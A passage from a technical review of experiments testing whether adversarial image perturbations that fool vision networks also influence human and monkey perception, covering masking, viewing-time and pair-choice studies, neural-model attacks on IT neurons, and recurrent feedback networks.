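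A masked exposure of 63 ms is best described as reducing recurrent processing, particularly over long loops, rather than eliminating it. Xie and colleagues showed a mask after about half that time and still found sustained activity in higher areas. Maniquet and colleagues note that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one non-feedforward connection running alongside it, so a mask at 63 ms comes too late to block many short routes.

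A defender of the first view can therefore more plausibly attribute people's large advantage over networks in the timed task to surviving recurrence. But the same argument weakens the positive evidence for that view, because if recurrence was still active while the perturbations influenced people, their bias towards the attacker's target can't be attributed to the first pass alone. Likewise, people's failure to recognise Feather and colleagues' masked metamers doesn't establish what the first pass can or can't do by itself.

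Elsayed and colleagues also didn't test the same 63 ms exposure without a mask. Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly included unmasked trials for this kind of comparison. Without such trials, the adversarial experiment can't separate the effect of interrupting recurrence from the effect of a short exposure. Masks and short exposures both reduce the forward signal, and people who have seen a picture less clearly may be easier to push towards a wrong answer.

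## Do perturbations still influence people who can look as long as they like?

On the first view, a perturbation should lose its influence once people have time to look. Counting mistakes in an untimed task can't by itself show that this happens. Elsayed and colleagues warned that a weak influence may not show up when people are nearly always right.

### Why accuracy can hide an influence

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each look at a photograph of a cat gives the viewer some evidence for "cat" over "dog". The evidence averages $m$, varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and leads to the answer "cat" whenever it is above zero. Then

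$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(m)$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point $m$ standard deviations above its middle. Now suppose a perturbation always subtracts 0.3 from the evidence.

| | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Trials needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long look ($m = 3$) | 99.9% | 99.7% | About 8,400 |
| Brief look ($m = 1$) | 84.1% | 75.8% | About 360 |

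(The last column is the number of trials with each type of picture that would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.)

The perturbation is equally strong in both rows. It lowers accuracy less after a long look only because the viewer has collected more evidence for the cat, and the calculation does not require recurrent processing to act on the perturbation. If recurrence had removed the perturbation entirely, accuracy after a long look would be 99.9% instead of 99.7%, a difference that a few accidental presses of the wrong button would hide.

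Recurrent processing might still be part of why $m$ rises with time. In that case it would protect people by outweighing the perturbation rather than correcting it, and a stronger attack would still succeed. A perturbation that subtracted 3 would bring accuracy after a long look down to 50%.

Experimenters can get around the problem by showing two versions of the same photograph and asking which looks more like a dog. Both versions contain the same cat, so $m$ cancels out. If one version has 0.3 more evidence for "dog" than the other, the viewer picks it with probability $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt{2})$, or about 58%, whatever the value of $m$. (The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the evidence from each of the two pictures varies.)

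### Errors with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that included all seven of the 2018 researchers, used both methods in 2023. For Experiment 1, they reanalysed the data from the 38 people in the original brief-exposure experiment, so it isn't a replication. Across the three pairs of classes, error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) on attacked pictures than on pictures with a flipped perturbation.

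In a new version of the cat and dog task, fifty people recruited online looked at each picture for as long as they wanted. They were wrong about 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls (p < 0.001).

The effect therefore did not disappear with longer viewing, at least for perturbations as large as ε = 32. The difference of 4.6 points falls within the range for brief exposures, though the comparison is rough because the brief-exposure figure covers three pairs of classes and came from people in a laboratory. In the units of the illustration, the evidence fell from 1.35 to 1.10.

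An error rate of 8.9% is high for people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. Some participants may not have paid much attention, and a control perturbation of this strength probably made some pictures hard to recognise. Inattention should add errors to both types of picture, so it doesn't explain the extra errors on the attacked ones.

Veerabadran and colleagues also caution that this result may arise because a perturbation that lines up with the cat hides more of its important parts than a flipped one does. They accept that this could explain some of the effect in the brief experiment too. The untimed control is good evidence that the perturbations still affect people after a long look, but it doesn't establish that they push people towards the attacker's class.

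### Comparing two versions of one picture

Experiments 2, 3 and 4 tested whether perturbations influence people's choices when viewing time is unlimited. Participants saw two versions of one photograph with a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?", and both versions stayed on the screen until they chose. Each person completed 96 of these trials online, plus eight with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered picture of a dog next to one of a cat. Failing one of the eight ended the session and removed the person's data, except in Experiment 4, which allowed one failure.

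The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks, with ε set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. The largest ε was half the size used in 2018.

They also wanted the perturbations to keep working on different screens and from different distances and angles. At each step of the attack, they rotated the picture by up to 30°, shrank it to as little as half its width and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width, all at random. They then looked for the altered picture $X'$ that worked best on average over these transformations $t$:

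$$\max_{X'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[ \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(X')) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X' - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This should make the perturbation less sensitive to how people look at the picture, including the eye movements that could have weakened the 2018 attack.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding the simulated retina and did not detect a reliably strong increase in people's bias. This makes the retina a less convincing example for Firestone's first rule, that machines should be given human limits.

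| | The two versions | People | Choices of the predicted version above 50% (95% confidence interval) | Cohen's $d$ at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| Experiment 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
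| Experiment 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Experiments 2 and 3 used dogs, birds and bottles as well as cats, and Experiment 4 had three other pairs of targets: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, and elephant and clock. Each experiment therefore had four conditions, with about 100 people in each. People chose the predicted version significantly more than half the time in all twelve conditions, though they were more sensitive to some classes than to others. The bias grew with ε in every experiment.

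### What each comparison rules out

In Experiment 2, people judged which of two cat pictures looked more cat-like. This is the most natural question, since one cat can easily look more cat-like than another. But the perturbations may have sharpened one cat and blurred the other, and a sharper picture of a cat looks more like a cat even if the perturbation contains nothing specific to cats.

Experiment 3 controls for this with the mirrored perturbation. Mirroring is a stricter control than the upside-down flip used in 2018, because the left and right sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. A perturbation may still be easier to see when it fits the picture, so people might simply choose the version that looks more distorted. A further experiment confirmed that the attacked versions looked more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that people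 did not base their choices on this.

Experiment 4 addresses both worries by alternating between two questions across blocks of trials. People chose the more cat-like version from a pair in some blocks, and the more truck-like version from the same kind of pair in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would be right on one question and wrong on the other, and so would score 50%. People could score higher only if their choices depended on which class the question named, which makes this the best of the three designs.

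The drawback is that people had to answer a strange question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. They may have interpreted it in different ways, but that should bring the rate closer to 50%, so it can't easily explain a rate above 50%.

The researchers also checked some simpler explanations:

- A few unusual pictures could have produced the whole effect in Experiment 4. But the bias varied from picture to picture roughly along a bell curve in nearly all conditions, with no sign of a small group of outliers.
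- People might have responded only to perturbations that stood out, such as a texture in a plain sky. The researchers found no good evidence that more noticeable perturbations had more influence.
- The perturbations might have turned the pictures into pictures of something else. When people classified single attacked images, however, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

### How small the influence is

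People were still biased at ε = 2 in all three experiments, and the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p ≤ 0.002). A Cohen's $d$ of 0.18 means the average bias was about a fifth of the standard deviation between people.

In Experiment 4, this bias led participants to choose the predicted version on 52% of trials. If each person's 96 trials were divided equally among the four perturbation sizes, a typical participant would have picked the predicted version about 12.5 times out of 24, instead of the 12 expected by chance. This difference is too small to notice in one person's answers, and detecting it takes hundreds of people.

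Veerabadran and colleagues also gave a held-out network the same choice between two options, so that it faced a transfer attack, as the people did.

| Experiment 4, ε = 2 | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the attacked direction | 52% | 85.3% |
| Points above chance | 2 | 35.3 |
| Difference in evidence that would produce this rate in the illustration | 0.07 | 1.5 |

The effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people based on the second row, and about 21 times as large based on the third. The latter estimate is rougher because a network always produces the same output for the same pair, so its percentage reflects only differences between pictures, while people's answers also vary from one trial to the next.

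Inattention explains very little of this gap. If people had answered at random on one trial in ten, their rate on the other trials would still be only 52.2%. Ordinary screens may have displayed some changes of 2 levels poorly, which would weaken the attack on people but not on the network.

This is one of the fairer comparisons available because it removes the time limit and gives both people and networks two options. It supports the second view in one respect, since a more sensitive question revealed an influence that ordinary classification would probably have missed. But changing the question and the viewing time still left a large gap between people and networks.

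The network's bias on a picture only weakly predicted people's bias on the same picture. The correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, all statistically reliable. Noise must have lowered them somewhat, because only about 24 people judged each picture, so the estimate of people's bias on any one picture could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

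If people are sensitive to these perturbations because networks are built somewhat like the visual system, then perturbations from the most brain-like networks should influence people most. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by comparing convolutional networks, whose layout is inspired by the visual cortex, with self-attention networks (transformers), which relate distant parts of a picture directly. The visual system has no obvious way to do this.

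The convolutional and self-attention networks had the same training data and were about equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%, respectively). In a new version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both rates were significantly above chance, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.062).

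Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. The 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one perturbed with each kind of network, both toward the same class and at ε = 16. They chose the self-attention version as the more cat-like (or dog-like, and so on) 60% to 63% of the time, the largest effect in the paper (Cohen's $d$ = 0.91).

The researchers think shape is the likely reason. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, the self-attention network followed shape somewhat more often than the convolutional network (46.9% against 41.7%). Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

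But Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard that makes Experiment 4 convincing, a second question that reverses the correct answer. Both versions targeted the same class, so people may have preferred the one with more visible structure whatever the class. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two types of picture, but that doesn't rule out a general preference for edges. It is also surprising that the preference here was 10 to 13 percentage points when the difference in the earlier test was only one point, though the two tests may have used perturbations of different sizes.

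The safer conclusion is that perturbations from both kinds of network influence people, so a network's close resemblance to the brain's wiring can't be the main reason they do. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This counts against a strong form of the third view, that people and networks share no useful features, but they could still give the shared features very different weights.

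The paper also gives four possible reasons why perturbations affect people so much less than networks. Networks learn from a poorer range of images, usually learn only to classify, have no explicit representation of depth or of separate objects, and usually lack recurrent connections. None of the paper's five experiments tests which of these matters most.

### What "more cat-like" means

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, describes a vase of flowers perturbed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. Neither version looks anything like a cat. Participants typically said their choice felt arbitrary, and they still saw the original object clearly.

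A person can choose one vase image as more cat-like than another without mistaking either for a cat. The choice requires only slightly more evidence for "cat" from one image than from the other, whereas calling a vase a cat would require more evidence for "cat" than for "vase". The influence measured at ε = 2 is far too weak to change what people recognise. Subtracting 0.07 in the original illustration would lower accuracy after a long look from 99.87% to 99.83%.

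The forced choice makes such a weak influence measurable. Some experiments deliberately avoid it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an untimed task with ten class labels and a "Cannot tell" button, which keeps lucky guesses from being counted as recognition. If Experiment 4 had included such a button, many people would probably have pressed it at ε = 2. The bias might then have disappeared from the data, even though the perturbation would still have influenced people who felt too unsure to answer. Asking people how confident they are, as Reznik and colleagues did in their own untimed task, would reveal that uncertainty while still requiring them to choose.

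Another objection is that people may have been making educated guesses, as Dujmović and colleagues argued they did with fooling images. In Experiments 2 to 4, people couldn't use the colours and objects of the original photograph to choose, because both versions share them, but they could have guessed from the perturbation itself. At ε = 16, someone might notice a faint furry texture and conclude that it was the "cat" version. Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, although the instructions told them to use their own perceptual judgement.

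Guesswork is a much less plausible explanation at ε = 2, where the two versions look practically identical. The best evidence that perturbations affect perception itself therefore comes from the smallest ones, which also have the smallest effect. At larger sizes, perception and guesswork may both contribute.

Information about the attacker's class remained available to people who had plenty of time, so recurrent processing evidently doesn't remove all of it. The first view could still be right in a weaker form, in which recurrence greatly reduces the perturbation's influence or stops it from determining what people recognise. The pair experiments can't test this, because we can't tell from a small bias after a long look how large it was after the first pass.

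### Other tests of longer viewing

No independent team appears to have repeated the pair experiments. In *Author Correction*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2024) corrected the picture credits and added missing references but did not change the results. The more relevant later evidence is that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks affect people more strongly.

In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, researchers perturbed photographs to stop people from recognising which of nine categories each belonged to. They showed the pictures for 200 ms, then repeated the test with a subset at exposures from 17 to 800 ms. The perturbations disrupted recognition at a largely stable rate, which held up at the longer exposures and was about the same or modestly higher at the shorter ones.

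These perturbations were limited in overall size rather than at each pixel. If the change were spread evenly over the picture, each colour value could shift by about 13 levels. Random changes up to one and a half times as large had almost no effect on people, who made errors on 13.4% of those pictures and 11.6% of clean ones. So the computed pattern, not just the amount of change, must have caused the disruption.

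If recurrent processing corrected these errors over a few hundred milliseconds, the error rate should have fallen clearly between 17 and 800 ms. It was only modestly higher at short exposures, which is consistent with a small correction at most. However, the short exposures are less informative than they seem, because the nine buttons appeared immediately after the picture, with no mask to interrupt recurrent processing. The long exposures are better evidence because the perturbations still influenced people at 800 ms, which is enough time for extensive recurrent processing and a few eye movements.

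Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also found that people misread attacked pictures, and they suggest extra time may not help. They attacked their best adversarially trained network with ε = 8 on 10,000 very small photographs from ten classes. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures the network got wrong. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions.

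Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a general estimate. They also labelled the attacked versions before the clean ones, so familiarity with the pictures may have helped them with the clean versions. Every picture had already misled the network, so the sample was not random. If the raters had also labelled all the other pictures, and made no mistakes on them, their accuracy on the full set would have been about 90%.

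Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as "invalid" because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, or about 280 pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. One could say that the attack fooled the raters, or that it turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Either way, looking more carefully did not lead most raters to the original class. These perturbations were only a quarter as large as those in the 2018 experiment, so the network an attacker uses can matter more than how much the attacker may change each pixel.

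## Are people and networks attacked with equal strength?

In most comparisons, the network faces a white-box attack, but people face only a transfer attack, because nobody has access to a brain's parameters. This difference could give them different error rates even if people and networks were equally vulnerable.

The target of an attack matters a great deal. For instance, the four networks that Reznik and colleagues attacked agreed with people much less often on images aimed at the network being tested than on images aimed at one of the other three.

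### Why a failed attack sets no upper limit

Let $r(x)$ be a system's response to a picture $x$, such as a neuron's firing rate or the proportion of people who answer "cat". The system's sensitivity to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ is the largest change that any of them can cause:

$$s(x, \epsilon) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \lvert r(x) - r(x + \delta) \rvert$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each value by a fixed amount, there would be $2^{150{,}528}$ perturbations to choose from, and an experiment tries only a handful. An untested perturbation might cause a bigger change, so the biggest change found so far is only a lower limit on $s$. If a perturbation computed on a network has no effect on people, we learn very little about how other perturbations of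 the same size would affect them.

Experimenters can make the test fairer by weakening the attack on the network or strengthening the attack on people. They can weaken the attack on the network by computing the perturbation on other networks, so that people and the network both face a transfer attack. Veerabadran and colleagues did this in their pair experiments, where the smallest perturbations moved a held-out network to 85.3% and people to 52%. But the held-out network had learned much the same task as the networks used for the attack, so the perturbation transferred to it more easily than to people.

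The other way is to strengthen the attack on people. An experimenter could fit a model to a person's responses, attack the model, show the person the resulting pictures, and use the new responses to improve the model. An equal test would repeat this until the effect stopped growing, and would limit the attack on the network to the same number of pictures and equally crude answers. Nobody has done all of this with human observers, but several teams have done part of it.

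Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, 2020) attacked monkeys and people using a model of face-selective neurons in a monkey. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, 2022) updated a model of IT neurons with each day's recordings. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025) used a similar model to steer several groups of neurons at once. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) tested people with perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks. Their paper is the preprint of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, whose test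 of viewing times was discussed in the previous section.

### Putting the perturbations on one scale

These papers measure the size of a perturbation differently, so one called small in one paper can be large by another's measure. Some limit the change to each pixel to at most ε. Others limit the perturbation's Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), usually with intensities rescaled from 0 to 1.

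Take the ε of 32 that Elsayed and colleagues used, and suppose the attacker changes every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by the full amount. On the 0–1 scale, each value changes by 32/255, or about 0.125, so the norm is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{150{,}528 \times \left(\tfrac{32}{255}\right)^2} \approx 388 \times 0.125 \approx 48.7$$

To go the other way, divide the norm by 388 and multiply by 255. A norm of 30 is an average change of about 20 levels out of 255. (Strictly, this is a root-mean-square average, which gives large changes extra weight.)

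Yuan and colleagues use a third measure, the mean squared error, which is the square of this average. Their range of 200 to 800 therefore corresponds to an average of about 14 to 28 levels. Their formula for the norm counts one colour channel, while Guo and colleagues count three, so the two papers give different norms for the same pictures. The norms in the table all use three channels.

| | Who saw the pictures, and for how long | Average change, in levels | Euclidean norm | What the researchers measured |
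|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | People, 63–71 ms, then masks | Up to 32 (40 in one condition) | Up to 49 (61) | Choice between two classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pair experiments | People, no time limit | Up to 2–16 | Up to 3–24 | Choice between two versions of a picture |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two monkeys, 100 ms; people, 1 or 1.5 s (the paper gives both) | 14–28 | 21–43 | Activity of face-selective neurons; choice between two categories |
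| Guo and colleagues | A monkey, 100 ms | 0.7–6.6 | 1–10 | Firing at 21 sites in IT |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | People, 200 ms, no mask | Up to 33, with the main results at 20 | Up to 50, with the main results at 30 | Choice among nine categories |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2025 | Three monkeys, 100 or 180 ms | No pixel limit in the attack | No limit | Combined activity of about six to ten IT sites |

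Two perturbations with the same norm can look very different, because the attacker may concentrate the change in part of the image. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1.73. With a norm of 30, an attacker could turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of about 17 by 17, or draw a shape that covers nearly a tenth of the picture and differs from its background by a quarter of the intensity range. Limiting the change to 20 intensity levels per pixel would rule out both.

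The norm also depends on the number of pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues used an ε of 8 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which allows a norm of at most 1.7. The same ε on a 224-by-224 picture allows a norm of up to 12.2. The average change in levels is therefore better for comparing attacks on pictures of different sizes.

### An attack built from a monkey's neurons

Yuan and colleagues recorded 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey's IT cortex while it looked at about 1,000 pictures, then fitted a formula to predict the neurons' responses from a network's activity. The fit was moderate at best. They report that the formula explained around 40% of the variation in responses, but they also give an average correlation of 0.4, which would normally mean about 16%.

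The researchers then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce. At the largest distortion size, 28 levels, online participants called 64% of these faces monkeys. For the most effective untargeted distortion of the same size, the figure was 14%.

Perturbations of the same sizes made with 14 ordinary networks were generally ineffective on both people and monkey neurons. But the attack through the neural model shows that people are susceptible to perturbations of 28 levels, at least when the task is to tell human faces from monkey faces. Someone who had tested only the perturbations from ordinary networks might have wrongly concluded that people resist changes of that size.

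The neural model was less useful for making monkey faces look human or noise look like a face. Blending in a real human face worked best for both, succeeding 77% and 94% of the time, respectively. The limit on the size of changes, 28 levels, was also about enough to blend a human face halfway into the most similar of 250 monkey faces, so some of the altered pictures may have been partly monkey.

For each type of attack, Yuan and colleagues estimated how large a change to the image would succeed half the time. People needed a mean squared error of 750 to see human faces as monkeys, and 550 for the reverse. The networks needed only 2.1 and 4.3 under white-box attack. The researchers describe this as a difference of over 100 times, but squaring exaggerates it. The square roots, in pixel levels, are about 27 and 23 for people and 1.4 and 2.1 for the networks, a difference of 11 to 19 times. The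 researchers add that the comparison is probably still too favourable to people, because attacks on the networks were much easier to optimise.

A white-box attack can also miss the smallest change that would fool a network. One attack needed a mean squared error of 5,310 to make networks classify noise as a human face, although replacing the noise with the nearest face would have fooled them completely with an error of about 1,880. Such a miss can make a network look more robust than it is, though attackers can usually keep searching until they are fairly sure that no much smaller change would work.

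### How sensitive single neurons are

Guo and colleagues spent six days repeatedly attacking a monkey's neurons, recording the responses and refitting their model. On the first day they showed 1,000 photographs with perturbed versions of each, and overnight they used the responses to improve the model. With the smallest perturbations (a norm of 1, or 0.7 levels), the change in firing they could produce grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The neurons presumably stayed much the same while the attack improved, which is good evidence that a single attempt with a rough model badly underestimates sensitivity.

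Neurons and network units can be compared by dividing each one's largest change in response by how much its response normally varies from photograph to photograph. In an ordinary network, the perturbations changed a typical unit's response by more than ten times its normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

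This last result is stronger because the attack on the neurons had less access than the attacks on the networks. The networks faced white-box attacks, with the best of 100 searches used for each unit, while the neurons faced an attack through an imperfect model. A better attack on the neurons could only make them look more sensitive. But the result comes from spikes counted 70 to 170 ms after each picture appeared, at 21 sites in one animal. That window mixes the first pass with some recurrent processing, so it can't show whether sensitivity falls later.

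The researchers took pictures from an individual site's least preferred category, such as dogs, and perturbed them until the site responded as strongly as it did to its most preferred category. The perturbations needed had an average norm of 4, or 2.6 levels. At a norm of 10, the sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred category to people.

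### From neurons to the observer

A large change in one neuron's response doesn't necessarily change what a person sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later brain area averages the responses of 100 neurons, and an attack shifts only one of them by 4 standard deviations. The average moves by just 0.04 of that neuron's standard deviation. An attack has to shift many neurons in a coordinated way to mislead the observer.

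Guo and colleagues also asked 50 people whether two briefly shown pictures were exactly the same. When the pictures differed only by a perturbation with a norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. They got 97% of the obvious trials right, so they were clearly paying attention. Perturbations that measurably changed a monkey's IT activity were therefore practically invisible to people.

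Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why recognition seems so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. Recognition may only seem robust because nobody has attacked it well enough. Or the brain may correct errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area. Error correction is close to the first view, but it doesn't require recurrence, because simple averaging in a single forward pass would also cancel out a change in a few neurons.

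The 2025 study by Gaziv and colleagues was a step towards coordinated attacks. On one day, the researchers recorded how a small group of IT sites responded to at least 10,000 photographs, and they fitted a model overnight. They then chose a target pattern, such as "raise sites 1 and 4 and leave the others alone", and perturbed new photographs to produce it. If $\Delta$ is the change in the group's activity and $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the target pattern, the intended effect is $\Delta \cdot \hat{u}$, and any other change is a side effect.

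The next day, the perturbed photographs moved the group by an average of about 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. A site's natural range is only about 4 standard deviations. The intended effect was about 2.6 times the typical side effect on a single picture. The effect was similarly strong when the monkeys saw sequences of views from one scene, with each view shown for 180 ms to imitate natural eye movements.

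These were groups of about ten sites, and IT has roughly ten million neurons. The researchers thought the perturbations looked nearly imperceptible, but they did not test whether anyone could see them, and they did not measure what the monkeys recognised. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, an attacker could control a good deal of neural activity without causing any errors.

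Their simulations also show how much weaker an attack is when it is designed on a fitted model rather than on the target itself. They replaced the monkey's neurons with units from their own network, then tried to control those units using a copy fitted to the units' responses. Even with a training set as large as ImageNet, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was a fifth of what the copy predicted. A real brain differs from the network in many more ways than the copy did, so attacks designed on models like this one are probably much weaker than a white-box attack on the brain would be.

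### Perturbations that change people's answers

Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 study tested people directly. If the units of adversarially trained networks are about as sensitive as IT neurons, and small perturbations can still fool those networks, then people might have similar weaknesses that perturbations made with ordinary networks don't reveal. The researchers perturbed photographs of animals using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one network design. The 119 participants again chose from nine categories.

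With a norm of 30 (20 levels), perturbations from an adversarially trained network made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. On photographs from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

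To make the attacker's access to people and networks more equal, the researchers also tested a second network with perturbations computed on the first. The two networks had the same design and the same adversarial training but different random starting values. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did for the same amount of disruption.

This gap is much smaller than the 11 to 19 times in Yuan and colleagues' study, but Yuan and colleagues compared people with ordinary networks, while Gaziv and colleagues compared them with adversarially trained ones. The second network was also very similar to the first, so the attack should transfer to it more easily than to a person. With a better model of human vision, researchers might find smaller perturbations that work on people, which would shrink the factor of two. Gaziv and colleagues treat their results for people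 as lower limits.

The choice of substitute therefore makes a large difference, and McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) suggest why in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*. They fitted a range of networks to human fMRI recordings from areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes, then computed perturbations with norms of about 5 to change each model's predicted responses. The models built on ordinary networks predicted brain activity well, but a perturbation that changed one model's predictions often failed to change another's. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred better between models and changed the images in ways that people could interpret.

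These results come only from models, with no new brain recordings, so they don't prove that the second kind of perturbation would change human brain activity. They do fit Gaziv and colleagues' results. An ordinary network has many weaknesses of its own, and an attack will usually exploit those first. People's resistance to such an attack is good evidence that they don't share those weaknesses, which is part of what the third view claims, but it is poor evidence that they have none of their own.

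### When the picture itself has changed

A perturbation that makes most people say "dog" may have added a recognisable dog to the image, in which case they were right rather than fooled. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found it easy to fool people once the perturbation's norm exceeds 20, by pasting in a small object. Gaziv and colleagues' main results, from the same laboratory, use a norm of 30. They found that blending in a real photograph of the target category had no effect at this size, and people can ignore random changes of the same size. Neither result rules out that the attack added a recognisable animal.

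The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues shows how much this affects the comparison with networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They classed the other 727 as "invalid".

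| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16.8 | 17.0 |

Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores by about six points and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Invalid pictures help explain why neither people nor networks reach 100% on this test, but not why people do better. The removal even favours people slightly, since the raters' own answers determined which pictures to remove.

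The gap still comes from an unequal test. The attacker computed every perturbation against the network, so people faced only transferred attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures don't measure how people would perform against attacks designed for people.

Other researchers have seen the same problem at this perturbation size. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examines attacks that had reduced a defended system's accuracy almost to zero, and finds that they used perturbations much larger than the stated limit of 8/255. With the limit enforced, the system's accuracy was above 20% in a preliminary test. The attacks that still succeeded "not infrequently affected human perception in similar ways", though this is an informal observation.

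A fixed limit on how much each pixel may change cannot settle whether a picture still shows the same thing. A change of 8 levels usually leaves a cat looking like a cat if it was computed on an ordinary network, but it can make the cat look like something else if it was computed on a robust one. Researchers could instead have one group of people label the altered pictures with no time limit and a second group label them after a brief exposure. If only the second group gives the label the attacker intended, the perturbation has fooled them, but if both groups do, the picture probably does show something else.

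This wouldn't work for testing people who already have unlimited time, because their own answers would be the standard. Researchers could instead show them the original photograph afterwards and ask whether they can find its object in the altered version. If they can now point out the cat's ears and whiskers, they had missed evidence that was still there. If they still see only a dog, they were probably describing the picture correctly.

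## Does recurrence make artificial networks robust?

If recurrent processing protects people from adversarial images, adding it to a network should protect the network too. Engineers can test this more directly than neuroscientists, because they can add recurrent connections to a network and attack it with full access to its parameters. But adding these connections usually changes other things about the network and makes it harder to attack properly.

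### Feedback that rebuilds the picture

In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) built a network that repeatedly compares the picture with what its answer implies. The design was inspired by the theory that the brain uses an internal model of the world to predict what it sees. They cite Elsayed and colleagues' experiment as evidence that images can fool people when they have no recurrent feedback.

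Their network works as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the picture into a set of features, $h$.
2. The remaining layers process these features in the usual way and give each class a score. The network stores some details of this pass, such as which units were active.
3. Feedback connections run from the class scores back down through the layers. With the help of the stored details, they generate the features $g$ that a picture with those scores should have.
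4. The network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones.
5. It classifies the new features, then repeats the process from step 3.

The update in step 4 is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the features move. With $\eta = 0.1$, a feature with a value of 5 moves to 4.8 if the feedback generates a 3. If a perturbation has added faint traces of a dog to a cat, and "cat" still scores fairly well, the feedback can weaken those traces before the next pass. If the first pass is already confident that it's a dog, though, the feedback could just as easily strengthen them.

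The researchers first trained the network on ordinary small pictures of clothing, without any attacked ones. It still resisted attacks better than a network without feedback. Its answers improved over successive passes, and feedback helped most with large perturbations. The first view predicts this pattern.

They then combined feedback with adversarial training and tested the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacks had an ε of 8/255. Two of the four attacks below use projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack described at the start. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

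| Attack | Ordinary network | Feedback network, last pass | Feedback network, average of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PGD aimed at the first pass | 42.3 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| PGD aimed at the final answer | 42.3 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Attack without gradients, aimed at the first pass | 66.6 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| Attack without gradients, aimed at the final answer | 66.6 | 51.5 | 58.8 |

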